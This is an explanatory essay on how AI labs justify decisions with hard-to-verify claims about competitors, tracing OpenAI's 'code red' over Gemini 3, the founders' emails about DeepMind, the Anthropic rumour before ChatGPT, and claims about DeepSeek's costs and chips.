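# Unverifiable claims about competitors' progress as a justification for AI lab decisions

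## What labs claim about their rivals, and why outsiders cannot check it

AI labs often justify decisions such as speeding up a project, bringing forward a release or loosening a safety commitment by saying that a rival has caught up, will soon catch up, or would never hold back in the same position. Such arguments go back to at least 2015, when OpenAI was founded. Outsiders find them hard to assess because the lab usually keeps some of the evidence private.

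In November 2025, Google released a new model, Gemini 3 Pro. At the start of December, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. According to press accounts summarised by Fortune (2025), Altman told them it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and that OpenAI would put off other plans, including advertising, to improve the chatbot. The claim was that Google's model threatened OpenAI's main product, and the decision was about where OpenAI put its own staff and computing power. Anyone could try Gemini 3 and judge its quality, but only OpenAI had the full figures on whether ChatGPT's users were leaving.

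### What a competitor claim is about

A competitor claim is a lab's statement about a rival's capabilities, timeline, conduct or intentions that the lab gives as a reason for its own decision. When OpenAI launched its GPT-5.2 model on December 11, 2025, it published a score of 70.9% on its own test of professional tasks, against 59.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). This comparison is advertising, but it would become a competitor claim if OpenAI cited the gap to justify a decision, such as a shorter round of safety tests.

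Capability claims concern what a rival's model can do now, and how far outsiders can test them depends on what the rival has made available. Frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability at the time. Some are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and probe the model. Others are available only through an app or a paid API, so outsiders can put questions to the model but can't look inside it. An unreleased model is one that a lab has trained, and may use internally, but has not offered to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing such internal use, found from the little public evidence available that labs sometimes run frontier systems internally for long periods before release.

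A lab can have a better model than its best public one within days of a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that five days later the company revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A rival that judged OpenAI's abilities by testing Astra that week would have underestimated them.

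Timeline claims are about when a rival will reach some level of capability, and conduct claims are about how it behaves, such as whether it trains on smuggled chips, copies other labs' models or skimps on safeguards. Labs often need to make several kinds of claim at once. Anthropic's safety framework of May 2025, its published policy on which safeguards it applies at which level of capability, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent protections. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes this clause. The clause rests on the idea that Anthropic's marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what rivals' models already pose, would then be small. To invoke it, Anthropic would have to know how capable the other model was or soon would be,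 and how well its developer had protected it.

Claims about rivals' intentions are the hardest to document. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause in AI development "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. Lab leaders have made similar arguments. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies beating authoritarian states to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most work. OpenAI has also cited the race with China in arguing against particular rules, such as those on copyrighted material.

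*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an analysis that calls the US–China race largely "a fiction", promoted mostly in the West and often by people who stand to gain from it. According to the analysis, the real race to AGI is among companies based mainly in the United States. The paper also cites journalists who heard from President Biden's senior officials, in background conversations, that the aim of staying ahead of China was behind every move on AI. These remarks are decent evidence that the officials meant what they said, but no evidence of what Chinese developers intended.

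### How a lab learns about its rivals

The most reliable way to judge a rival's progress is to test the models it has released. Anthropic scores OpenAI's models on an internal index of overall ability. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published some of the scores in December 2026: 127 for GPT-4o, 142.5 for o1, 137 for GPT-4.5 and 149 for o3, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Kaplan used them to show how misleading pretraining loss can be as the only measure of ability. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and lower is better. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss despite the gap in their scores, and GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores worse.

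Tests also miss much about a model's safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour may not reveal every protection around it, and that labs withhold details for competitive, security or confidentiality reasons. Even a lab can be unsure what protections its own model needs. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025 while it was still working out whether the model required them. A lab that publishes its full test results also reveals part of its test suite, and rivals can then train their models to do well on those tests. A rival's own announcements are a poor substitute. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan's piece about 2024-generation models, answers its title's question with "Of course not" and argues that labs' published comparisons mislead other labs as well as customers and journalists.

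A lab's usage logs precisely record events on its own service, such as whether customers leave after a rival's launch, or whether a group of accounts is collecting answers on a scale that suggests distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. They cannot establish how good the rival's model is, or what the people behind those accounts did with the answers. Publishing the logs would expose customers' data and commercial figures, and revealing the patterns that identified one copier would help the next avoid detection.

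Labs also learn about rivals through hiring. Engineers who change employers know what their old team was attempting, though that knowledge goes out of date within months and trade-secret law limits what they may share. A lab that cited a new recruit as its source would expose the recruit and risk a lawsuit. Labs sometimes use hiring to send messages deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them. By Amodei's account, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice afterward. The motive is benign, but the example shows why a lab should be wary of what it hears from candidates, since a rival may have chosen the message.

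Labs also share suppliers and investors. Google competes with Anthropic, owns part of it and sells it computing capacity. A chip maker or cloud provider can see the size of a lab's order, which indicates the lab's resources fairly well but reveals much less about what it has achieved with them. Confidentiality agreements cover most of this information. Antitrust law also discourages sharing it, since rivals who exchange plans about future products or output, directly or through a common partner, risk being accused of collusion. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that even some useful forms of coordination on safety are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

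Government briefings may draw on intelligence about foreign developers that no company could gather. Their quality varies, and a lab that receives one can seldom question the source or repeat what it heard, because disclosure could expose an agent or an intercepted channel. The remaining source is rumour, which is sometimes right. The Information reported GPT-5.2's internal code name, "Garlic", and Altman alluded to it the day before the launch with a video of a garlic-heavy dish. But the people who start rumours have interests of their own. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an interview study about detecting loss of control over AI, one practitioner described the sector as a game of "hide-and-seek", in which dramatic accounts of what AI can do may serve investor relations as much as they describe real events. The study recommends reading labs' safety disclosures with the same suspicion.

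A lab that relies on these channels can easily misjudge its rivals, and Williams and colleagues expect bias to make this worse, since a company may overrate its own safeguards and underrate a rival's. A mistaken belief about who is ahead can itself do harm. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put participants in pairs as the heads of competing companies. Over ten rounds on average, they chose in each round whether to develop their technology safely or unsafely, and whoever had made the most progress at the end won. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. Both players saw the same information, whereas real labs hold private evidence, but a lab that wrongly believes it is losing may respond in the same way. Racing also adds to the ignorance that causes such mistakes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI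 Race* (2026) argues that it promotes secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

### Four degrees of checkability

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that today "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." This matters more for some claims than for others.

Outsiders can check some claims now. If a lab says a rival's released model writes better code than its own, anyone can run both on the same tasks. If a model is open-weight, outsiders can also examine how easily its safeguards can be removed.

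Other claims become checkable later, when a forecast reaches its date or somebody publishes old data. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5, its model of the early ChatGPT period. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's curve and remarked that labs "rarely share this kind of data". Anyone who had made claims about either lab's progress in the intervening years could now compare those claims with a record, though the labs themselves supplied it. Late disclosures also tend to be partial. Anthropic revealed at the same time that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used no more than 10^26 computing operations in training. In the discussion under backslashN's Shortform (2026), on the forum LessWrong, backslashN took this as bad news for proposed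 treaties that would police AI by monitoring large computing clusters. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, answered that the strongest models could have used more, since Anthropic had said only "most".

A trusted third party can check some claims that the public cannot. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the first of the company's periodic assessments of catastrophic risk. The report relied heavily on unpublished material, such as internal test suites and monitoring for signs that research was accelerating. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what the reviewers received, including a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, and the reviewers try to mark which conclusions depend on non-public evidence. Amodei has since committed Anthropic to hosting outside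 evaluators with access like an employee's. A reviewer inside one lab can establish what evidence that lab holds about a rival and whether it supports the lab's claim, but finding out what the rival is doing requires access to the rival.

Some claims can never be checked. "If we had slowed down, they would have overtaken us" describes a history that did not happen. Bessent's statement is hard to check for a similar reason. If the belief that China will not pause keeps the United States from pausing, nobody finds out how China would have responded. Speeches, budgets and negotiations offer only indirect evidence, though a Chinese offer of a verified pause would count strongly against the claim.

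### Secret claims and empty ones

An unverifiable claim may well be true. Labs have reasons to withhold evidence even when their information is accurate, such as protecting a rival's former employee who gave it to them. Employees of frontier AI companies have also attested to the pressure their labs are under. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. These employees are better placed to describe their own companies than a lab is to describe a rival.

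Treating every private claim as false also has drawbacks. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two competing labs, each with its own private system for detecting danger. Each must decide whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. If one lab suspects the other of exaggerating the risk to slow it down, even a compelling warning may not lead the two to act together.

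A claim that no outcome could contradict is harder to check than one whose evidence is secret. Suppose a lab says that a rival will match its best model within six months but keeps its reasons to itself. A reviewer could still be shown the evidence, and after six months the public has at least a partial answer. But suppose the lab says only that rivals are "close behind". If a strong rival model appears, the lab can say it was right, and if none appears, it can say the rival is hiding one, which is always possible in an industry that keeps models unreleased. Either outcome is about as probable if the claim is false as if it is true, so the public learns almost nothing from it. Access to the lab's files would not help, because the claim is too vague for any document to refute. Labs can make such claims checkable without revealing any secrets by naming a capability and a date.

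### Five questions for any competitor claim

The same questions apply to a lab that stresses safety and to one that does not:

1. What did the lab claim?
2. Which decision did the claim support?
3. What did the lab disclose?
4. What came to light later?
5. Would the decision have differed had the claim been false?

The public first learned of Altman's code red memo from the press. Later, on the day GPT-5.2 came out, Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 "has had less of an impact on our metrics than we feared", The Standard reported. The alarm had therefore been too strong by Altman's own account, but outsiders didn't know the metrics or how bad a result OpenAI had feared.

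The answer to the fifth question depends on the decision. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with GPT-5.2 but was not the reason it came out that week. Kahn noted that some customers had already been testing the model for several weeks, which would mean that OpenAI had finished it before the memo. OpenAI would probably have released it in much the same way without any scare about Google. It did shift staff and computing power towards ChatGPT in response to Gemini 3, but a weaker rival might have had the same effect. Altman regards new competitive threats as something like a pandemic, to be fought at once and with force, according to a person briefed on OpenAI's thinking whom Fortune (2025) cited in a later article. "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen," Altman has said. A company that follows that rule can act without knowing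 precisely how good a rival's model is.

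## What OpenAI believed about Google and Anthropic, 2015 to 2022

OpenAI's founders were worried about Google before OpenAI existed. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The two men launched OpenAI as a nonprofit that December. Within Google, they worried most about DeepMind, the London lab that Demis Hassabis had co-founded in 2010 and sold to Google in 2014.

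This email is public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging a breach of charitable trust. OpenAI (2024) responded that March with a post, *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, that included several of the founders' emails. Court filings revealed more, and in December OpenAI (2024) published a longer selection in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. The fullest collection is *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* on LessWrong. Its compiler checked every message against the originals.

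Both sides picked emails that helped their case, and the versions differ in places. In January 2018 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, sent Musk a list of possible board members. In the LessWrong version, Brockman wrote beside one name that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an industry body, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". OpenAI left that remark out of its December post.

### Founding a lab to beat Google

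Altman's email implied that Google would probably build AGI first and that this would be bad, but he gave no evidence for either claim. Musk had a reason for the second, testifying in 2026 that a conversation with Google's co-founder Larry Page had inspired him to start OpenAI. Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, a repost of a Verge article, reports Musk's claim that Page shrugged at the idea of AI wiping out humanity. A New York Times account, which a reader quoted in the discussion under the *OpenAI Email Archives*, gives this some support. It describes Page arguing in front of party guests that different kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win.

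The founders' view of their rivals also determined how much funding they announced. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. In November 2015, Musk told Brockman that they needed a much bigger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. OpenAI later said the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

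On December 11, the day OpenAI launched, Altman wrote to Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" in order to kill the project. He named no source, but asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later told Musk that in response, the day after the launch, OpenAI raised each salary by $100,000 from the $175,000 it had first offered, and asked staff to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers. The alarm had some basis. Musk testified before the trial, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, that Page, Hassabis and Google's other co-founder, Sergey Brin, did everything they could to keep Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist. But that testimony concerns one researcher and doesn't show that DeepMind planned to make offers to the whole team.

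Pay came up again in February 2016, when Brockman asked how far OpenAI should go to match other labs' offers. Musk told him to go higher, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". A few days earlier, Musk had guessed that the chance of DeepMind creating a real "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%. Sutskever replied the same day that nobody could build such a system yet, because the field lacked key ideas. DeepMind had not built one three years later, which is consistent with Musk's low estimate.

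Musk explained such views by writing that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", advice he repeated to OpenAI's leaders almost three years later. The rule makes sense for someone who fears complacency more than wasted effort. But it means that Musk's estimates of rivals were deliberately high, so a reader who wants his best estimate has to adjust them downward.

### What they thought Hassabis wanted

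The founders held even stronger views about Hassabis's intentions, with less evidence. Musk wrote in 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be terrible because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to Digitpatrox, Brockman testified in 2026 that Musk had been "very consistent and fixated" on Hassabis. He also testified that the first question he remembered Musk asking at an early dinner about AI was whether Hassabis was evil.

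Musk, Sutskever and Brockman drew opposite conclusions from the same fear. In 2017 Musk was negotiating for control of a planned for-profit version of OpenAI, which he wanted partly as a counterweight to Google. That September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that they shared his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They concluded that OpenAI should not adopt a structure in which Musk could become a dictator.

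Musk heard the most dramatic claims from Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for him and OpenAI. In February 2018 she told him that a good future was very unlikely unless someone slowed Hassabis down. She also passed on stories, some of them from Altman, that members of DeepMind's inner group met in a London coffee shop without their phones because they worried that Hassabis might spy on them. Real distrust among his closest colleagues would be worth knowing about, but the story had passed through at least two people who were competing with DeepMind before it reached Musk.

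The record has one relevant message from Hassabis. In January 2016 he wrote to Musk that publishing AI openly would not solve the safety problem and might be "actually very dangerous". The message is consistent with both sincere concern and a market leader's wish to protect its advantage. After reading it, Sutskever, OpenAI's chief researcher, partly agreed with Hassabis, even though he and his colleagues feared him, and told them that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI.

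Nando de Freitas, who worked at DeepMind for more than a decade and reported directly to Hassabis, called most of the emails' claims about the lab "absolute rubbish". He said its researchers were "simply scientists" who had opened their doors to Musk and others and seen that openness abused (The Decoder, *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"*, 2024). De Freitas had his own reputation and the lab's to defend, though by then he worked for Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner. He was also much closer to Hassabis than anyone who wrote the emails. Later events cannot settle whether he or the founders were right, because nobody has been in a position to set up an AGI dictatorship.

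### Google's computers and the case for a for-profit

By the summer of 2017 the founders were more worried about computing hardware than about people. Sutskever told Musk in June that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that the smallest computing cluster a lab needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. In July he estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, and that Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000. DeepMind had rented 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000.

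These are the most precise competitor claims in the emails. Sutskever gave no source, but he had worked at Google, and he added that heavy use at Brain "apparently" ate into DeepMind's quotas, which sounds like something a former colleague told him. Only Google could have confirmed or corrected the figures. The exact number mattered little, because even with a fifth as many chips, Brain would still have had more than 30 times as many as OpenAI.

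Nine days later Musk forwarded a news article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and wrote that the Chinese "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". He thought this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely and proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit doing research and hardware from 2018, and eventually a government project. The Chinese plan was public, but Musk himself added the claim about what China would do to OpenAI. In the published exchange, neither man asked how becoming a for-profit would make OpenAI's work harder to steal.

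Besides rivalry, OpenAI had another reason for seeking more money. By its own account, its founders realised in early 2017 that AGI would need billions of dollars a year in computing, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. AGI would have needed expensive computing even if Google had made no further progress, but without a rival, OpenAI could have spread the cost over more years. The need for billions *per year* therefore depended partly on competition.

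OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019 as a "capped-profit" company, in which the first investors could earn at most 100 times their stake and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. The draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk attributed the change to the growth of computing investment across the field and the nonprofit's failure to raise enough money. It did not mention Google or DeepMind, although much of the private argument had been about that one competitor.

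### The forecast of zero

Talks with Musk about control of OpenAI had broken down in September 2017, and by January 2018 he was arguing that it could not go on as it was. On January 31 Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to Musk's car company, Tesla, sent him a chart of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Karpathy cautioned that the measure was imperfect because not every company cares about publishing. Forty-two minutes later Musk forwarded the chart to OpenAI's leaders and told them they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

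Brockman answered that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers. He preferred to count major demonstrations of working systems and found two in the previous five years, one from DeepMind and one from OpenAI, whose bot had beaten top players in a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. This measure favored OpenAI about as much as counting papers favored Google. Karpathy made a better argument later that night. DeepMind had spent around $250 million in 2016, excluding computing costs, and Google's parent company had made about $20 billion in profit, so it could fund that spending indefinitely, while OpenAI was burning cash and could not keep spending that way.

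Karpathy proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla because he could see no other way to reach "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade". Musk agreed and called Tesla the only path with any hope, though he thought the hope was small. Both men worked at Tesla, and Musk had recently failed to get control of OpenAI by other means, so their pessimism about OpenAI's prospects suited their interests. It was probably still sincere, because Musk had earlier told associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that OpenAI might not catch up, and he was not seeking a deal from them.

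Musk left the board in February 2018. On December 26 he wrote to Sutskever and Brockman again, telling them that the chance of OpenAI "being relevant to DeepMind/Google without a dramatic change in execution and resources ..." He said that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He added that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of Demis. OpenAI blacked out the name when it published the email, but it appears in a version among the trial exhibits, which PC Gamer quotes.

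Musk's forecast of zero applied only to a future without a dramatic change, so OpenAI's later success does not show that it was wrong. After the forecast, OpenAI changed its legal structure, its main backer and its budget. Microsoft invested in 2019, ChatGPT made the company famous in 2022, and by May 2026 investors valued it at $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

| | OpenAI becomes relevant | OpenAI stays irrelevant |
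|---|---|---|
| **No dramatic change** | Musk was wrong | Musk was right, or at least not contradicted |
| **Dramatic change** | No test of the forecast | No test of the forecast |

Musk could have been proved wrong only if OpenAI had succeeded without a dramatic change, and OpenAI did change dramatically. The word "dramatic" also made his claim harder to refute, because there was no agreed way to measure it. If OpenAI had succeeded after a middling reform, Musk could have called that reform dramatic.

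Musk's next sentence, which called for billions per year immediately, is easier to test because it has a number in it. Microsoft's 2019 investment was far smaller, at $1 billion in total, and OpenAI released GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, in 2020. Whether GPT-3 already made OpenAI "relevant" to Google is debatable, but the demand looks too high, or at least too urgent. Musk was right that OpenAI would eventually need billions.

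Musk and Karpathy also made unqualified claims, which held up poorly. OpenAI found its capital without Tesla and in far less than a decade. By March 2019, Altman was already discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment. PC Gamer reports that a few days after the 0% email, Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they were no serious counterweight to Google and "will only get further behind", but OpenAI did not fall further behind. One reader of the *OpenAI Email Archives* suggested that Musk had relied too heavily on Karpathy's paper count, which seems fair, although Karpathy had included the right warning with it.

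Musk was right that Google led machine learning around 2015. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed under questioning in 2025 that Google had been by far the dominant player at that time. But Musk wrongly treated Google's lead in money, papers and staff as close to permanent.

Musk's warnings probably did not cause the change that saved OpenAI. Brockman had already agreed in January 2018 that OpenAI must change course, and by March Altman was designing an investment with capped returns for four or five large companies. Nine days before the 0% email, Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google, the competitor it was meant to beat, to Microsoft.

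Altman cited the email in court in May 2026 as evidence that Musk had left because he lost confidence and not over a principle, and testified that its words were "burned into my memory", Quartz (2026) reports. In its March 2024 post, OpenAI had written that Musk, on leaving, put its probability of success at 0, with no condition attached. Musk may have said exactly that in February 2018, and if so, he was plainly wrong. But this version is OpenAI's paraphrase, and the email Musk wrote includes the condition.

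### ChatGPT and the rumour about Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and by 2022 it was a rival to OpenAI, with both companies training large language models. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel (The Atlantic, 2023), reported that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had circulated at OpenAI before the launch, and that OpenAI's leaders had then pushed to release a chatbot within weeks. Hao returned to the episode in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). Briefly's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT and doubled in size. The result was pure chaos*, a summary of Hao's account, also describes a hasty decision under competitive pressure to release the existing GPT-3.5 model with a new chat interface.

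Nobody at OpenAI seems to have thought the stakes were high. Simon Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the Atlantic article, which reported that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch of ChatGPT. Some of those who did notice bet on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Brockman announced a million users within five days. The low expectations help to explain why OpenAI's leaders acted on a rumour about Anthropic. They expected a small research preview, so they had little reason to investigate what Anthropic was doing first.

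The rumour was partly right. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude, its chatbot, in the spring of 2022, so OpenAI's leaders were correct to take the rival seriously. But Anthropic also wrote that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it began deployment only once the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. Hao writes in her book that Anthropic had no release coming up at the time, which would mean that OpenAI rushed to beat a launch that was not imminent.

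How the rumour started is unclear. Some have guessed that somebody at OpenAI saw or heard about a demonstration of Claude. That would explain why the rumour was right that Claude worked but wrong about when Anthropic planned to sell it, since a demonstration wouldn't have revealed the timing.

There is better evidence for what OpenAI's leaders did than for what Anthropic intended. Hao and Warzel interviewed ten current and former OpenAI employees for their article, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*. People inside the company could know firsthand that managers were in a hurry and what reason they gave. But the interviews were for the whole article, so they can't be counted as ten sources for the rumour. The article also appeared within days of the OpenAI board firing Altman, before he had returned. Staff were then divided over whether the company moved too fast, so some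 of them had reason to stress the haste. Hao's book adds detail, but she also co-wrote the article, so the book is not really an independent source.

The main evidence that Anthropic held back a chatbot is its own statement, made after ChatGPT's success, when it was flattering to claim to have had one first. A company can also hold a product back because it is unreliable or because it lacks the computers to serve customers, and later remember the decision as a matter of principle. Claude's release date gives Anthropic's account some support. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT's release. If it had been about to launch in November, it would probably have followed sooner, unless ChatGPT's quality had convinced it that Claude needed more work.

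*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper on how governments and companies can make their promises credible, treated Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot as a costly signal of its commitment to safety. Helen Toner wrote the paper with two co-authors while she was a member of OpenAI's board. It contrasted the delay with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have set off elsewhere. Anthropic did give up the chance to be first, but the delay failed as a signal to OpenAI in 2022 because OpenAI's leaders could not see it. From outside, a lab that silently holds a model back looks the same as a lab that is about to release one. Anthropic could have announced that it had a chatbot and would wait to release it, but the announcement would have shown every competitor that such a chatbot was possible, and might have started the race Anthropic wanted to avoid.

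OpenAI would almost certainly have released a chatbot without the rumour. It had the model, and OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it wanted users' feedback, which was reason enough. The obvious alternative was to wait for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, on the same day as Claude. If OpenAI would otherwise have waited, a half-true rumour brought ChatGPT forward by about three and a half months. That was a small change to OpenAI's plans, but it also determined which company the public would associate with the technology.

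### How the public found out

Employees talked to reporters about the Anthropic rumour within a year of the launch, but the emails about DeepMind took years to become public. OpenAI published its first batch of emails almost nine years after Altman's first message about Google, and the trial came more than seven years after Musk's 0% forecast. By then OpenAI had long since raised the money and built the company discussed in the emails. OpenAI released its emails to defend itself against Musk, and Musk's side used what it had obtained through the court. Nobody published any of this material to let outsiders check a claim about a competitor. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* complains that Musk "cherry-picks" from Brockman's private journal, which OpenAI had to hand over in the lawsuit.

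Exhibits of this kind are easy to misread. PC Gamer quotes an undated note about "race dynamics vs Demis + brain" and the need to get there first. It attributes the note to Altman and wonders whether "brain" refers to neural chips, but the word almost certainly means Google Brain. The note reads like a private diary, so Brockman may well have written it.

The trial did not settle what anyone had believed. On May 18, 2026, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The claim against Microsoft also failed, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Because Google was not a party to the case, the exhibits contain a lot of evidence about what OpenAI's founders thought DeepMind was doing but little about its actual work.

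## How far behind Chinese developers are: claims and measurements since DeepSeek

Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so American labs can learn much more about their Chinese competitors than OpenAI's founders could about Google, whose work they had to guess at. This makes statements about how far China lags easier to check, at least in part, than most claims about competitors.

Claims about how far Chinese developers lag behind became common after January 20, 2025, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem at length before answering. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 performed about as well as o1, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. Within days the news had wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). Investors were alarmed that DeepSeek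 seemed to have nearly caught up, and more alarmed that it seemed to have done so for less than $6 million.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about chips and cost

The $6 million figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it released in December 2024 and then trained further to make R1. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Nvidia designed the H800 as a weakened chip for China, and the US government banned its export in October 2023. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek ran 2,048 chips at once, so the training took about two months.

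The same report stated that the figure covered only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the price of buying the chips. Many headlines said DeepSeek had built a frontier model for under $6 million, which DeepSeek had never claimed.

Outsiders can check whether the reported numbers fit together. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that the model reads. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters on any one token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

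6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that DeepSeek's final training run took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, and rates that estimate "confident". Dividing by the reported chip-hours gives about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, around a third of what an H800 can do at 16-bit precision. Competent engineers can achieve that, so the reported cost of the final run is plausible. Outsiders can check the parameter count in the published model, but they have only DeepSeek's word for the number of training tokens and the absence of expensive failed runs.

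### What American labs did with the news

Dario Amodei replied on January 29 with an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which called for the United States to keep and strengthen its limits on selling AI chips to China. He thought DeepSeek had produced a model close in performance to American models 7 to 10 months older, and for a good deal less money, but that the savings were much smaller than people were suggesting. He disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model at the time, had cost "a few $10M's" to train, but declined to give an exact figure.

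Amodei argued that V3's low cost was roughly in line with expectations. He said the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year, and he counted another factor of two because V3 was somewhat worse than the American models. A Chinese model about eight times cheaper than a year-old American one would therefore fit the trend. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost exactly eight times its figure for V3. This match is limited support for Amodei's argument, because Epoch labels the Sonnet estimate "speculative" and he was comparing costs rather than operations.

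Amodei's estimate of the lag also relied partly on private evidence, because he counted from when Anthropic had trained Sonnet, which only Anthropic knew. The public release dates, June 2024 for Sonnet and December 2024 for V3, are six months apart.

He was more careful about DeepSeek's chips. He repeated a report that it had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800 and the stronger, banned H100, but added that nobody could be certain it was true. A few days earlier, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, had told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not talk about them because of the export controls. He offered no documents. In June a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s, and Nvidia answered that its own review pointed to lawfully acquired H800s. The official was defending the controls, and Nvidia would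 have been embarrassed if its banned chips had turned up in China.

Amodei's demand for export controls didn't depend much on any of this. He had co-written an opinion article supporting them two weeks before R1 came out. After the release, he wrote that R1's success made the controls "even more existentially important". If R1 had failed, he could have argued that the controls were working.

Altman responded by calling R1 impressive for its price and promising, of OpenAI's own schedule, "we will pull up some releases." OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, but Altman had announced on January 17, before R1, that it would ship in about two weeks. OpenAI may well have brought other products forward, but outsiders can't identify them without knowing its earlier schedule.

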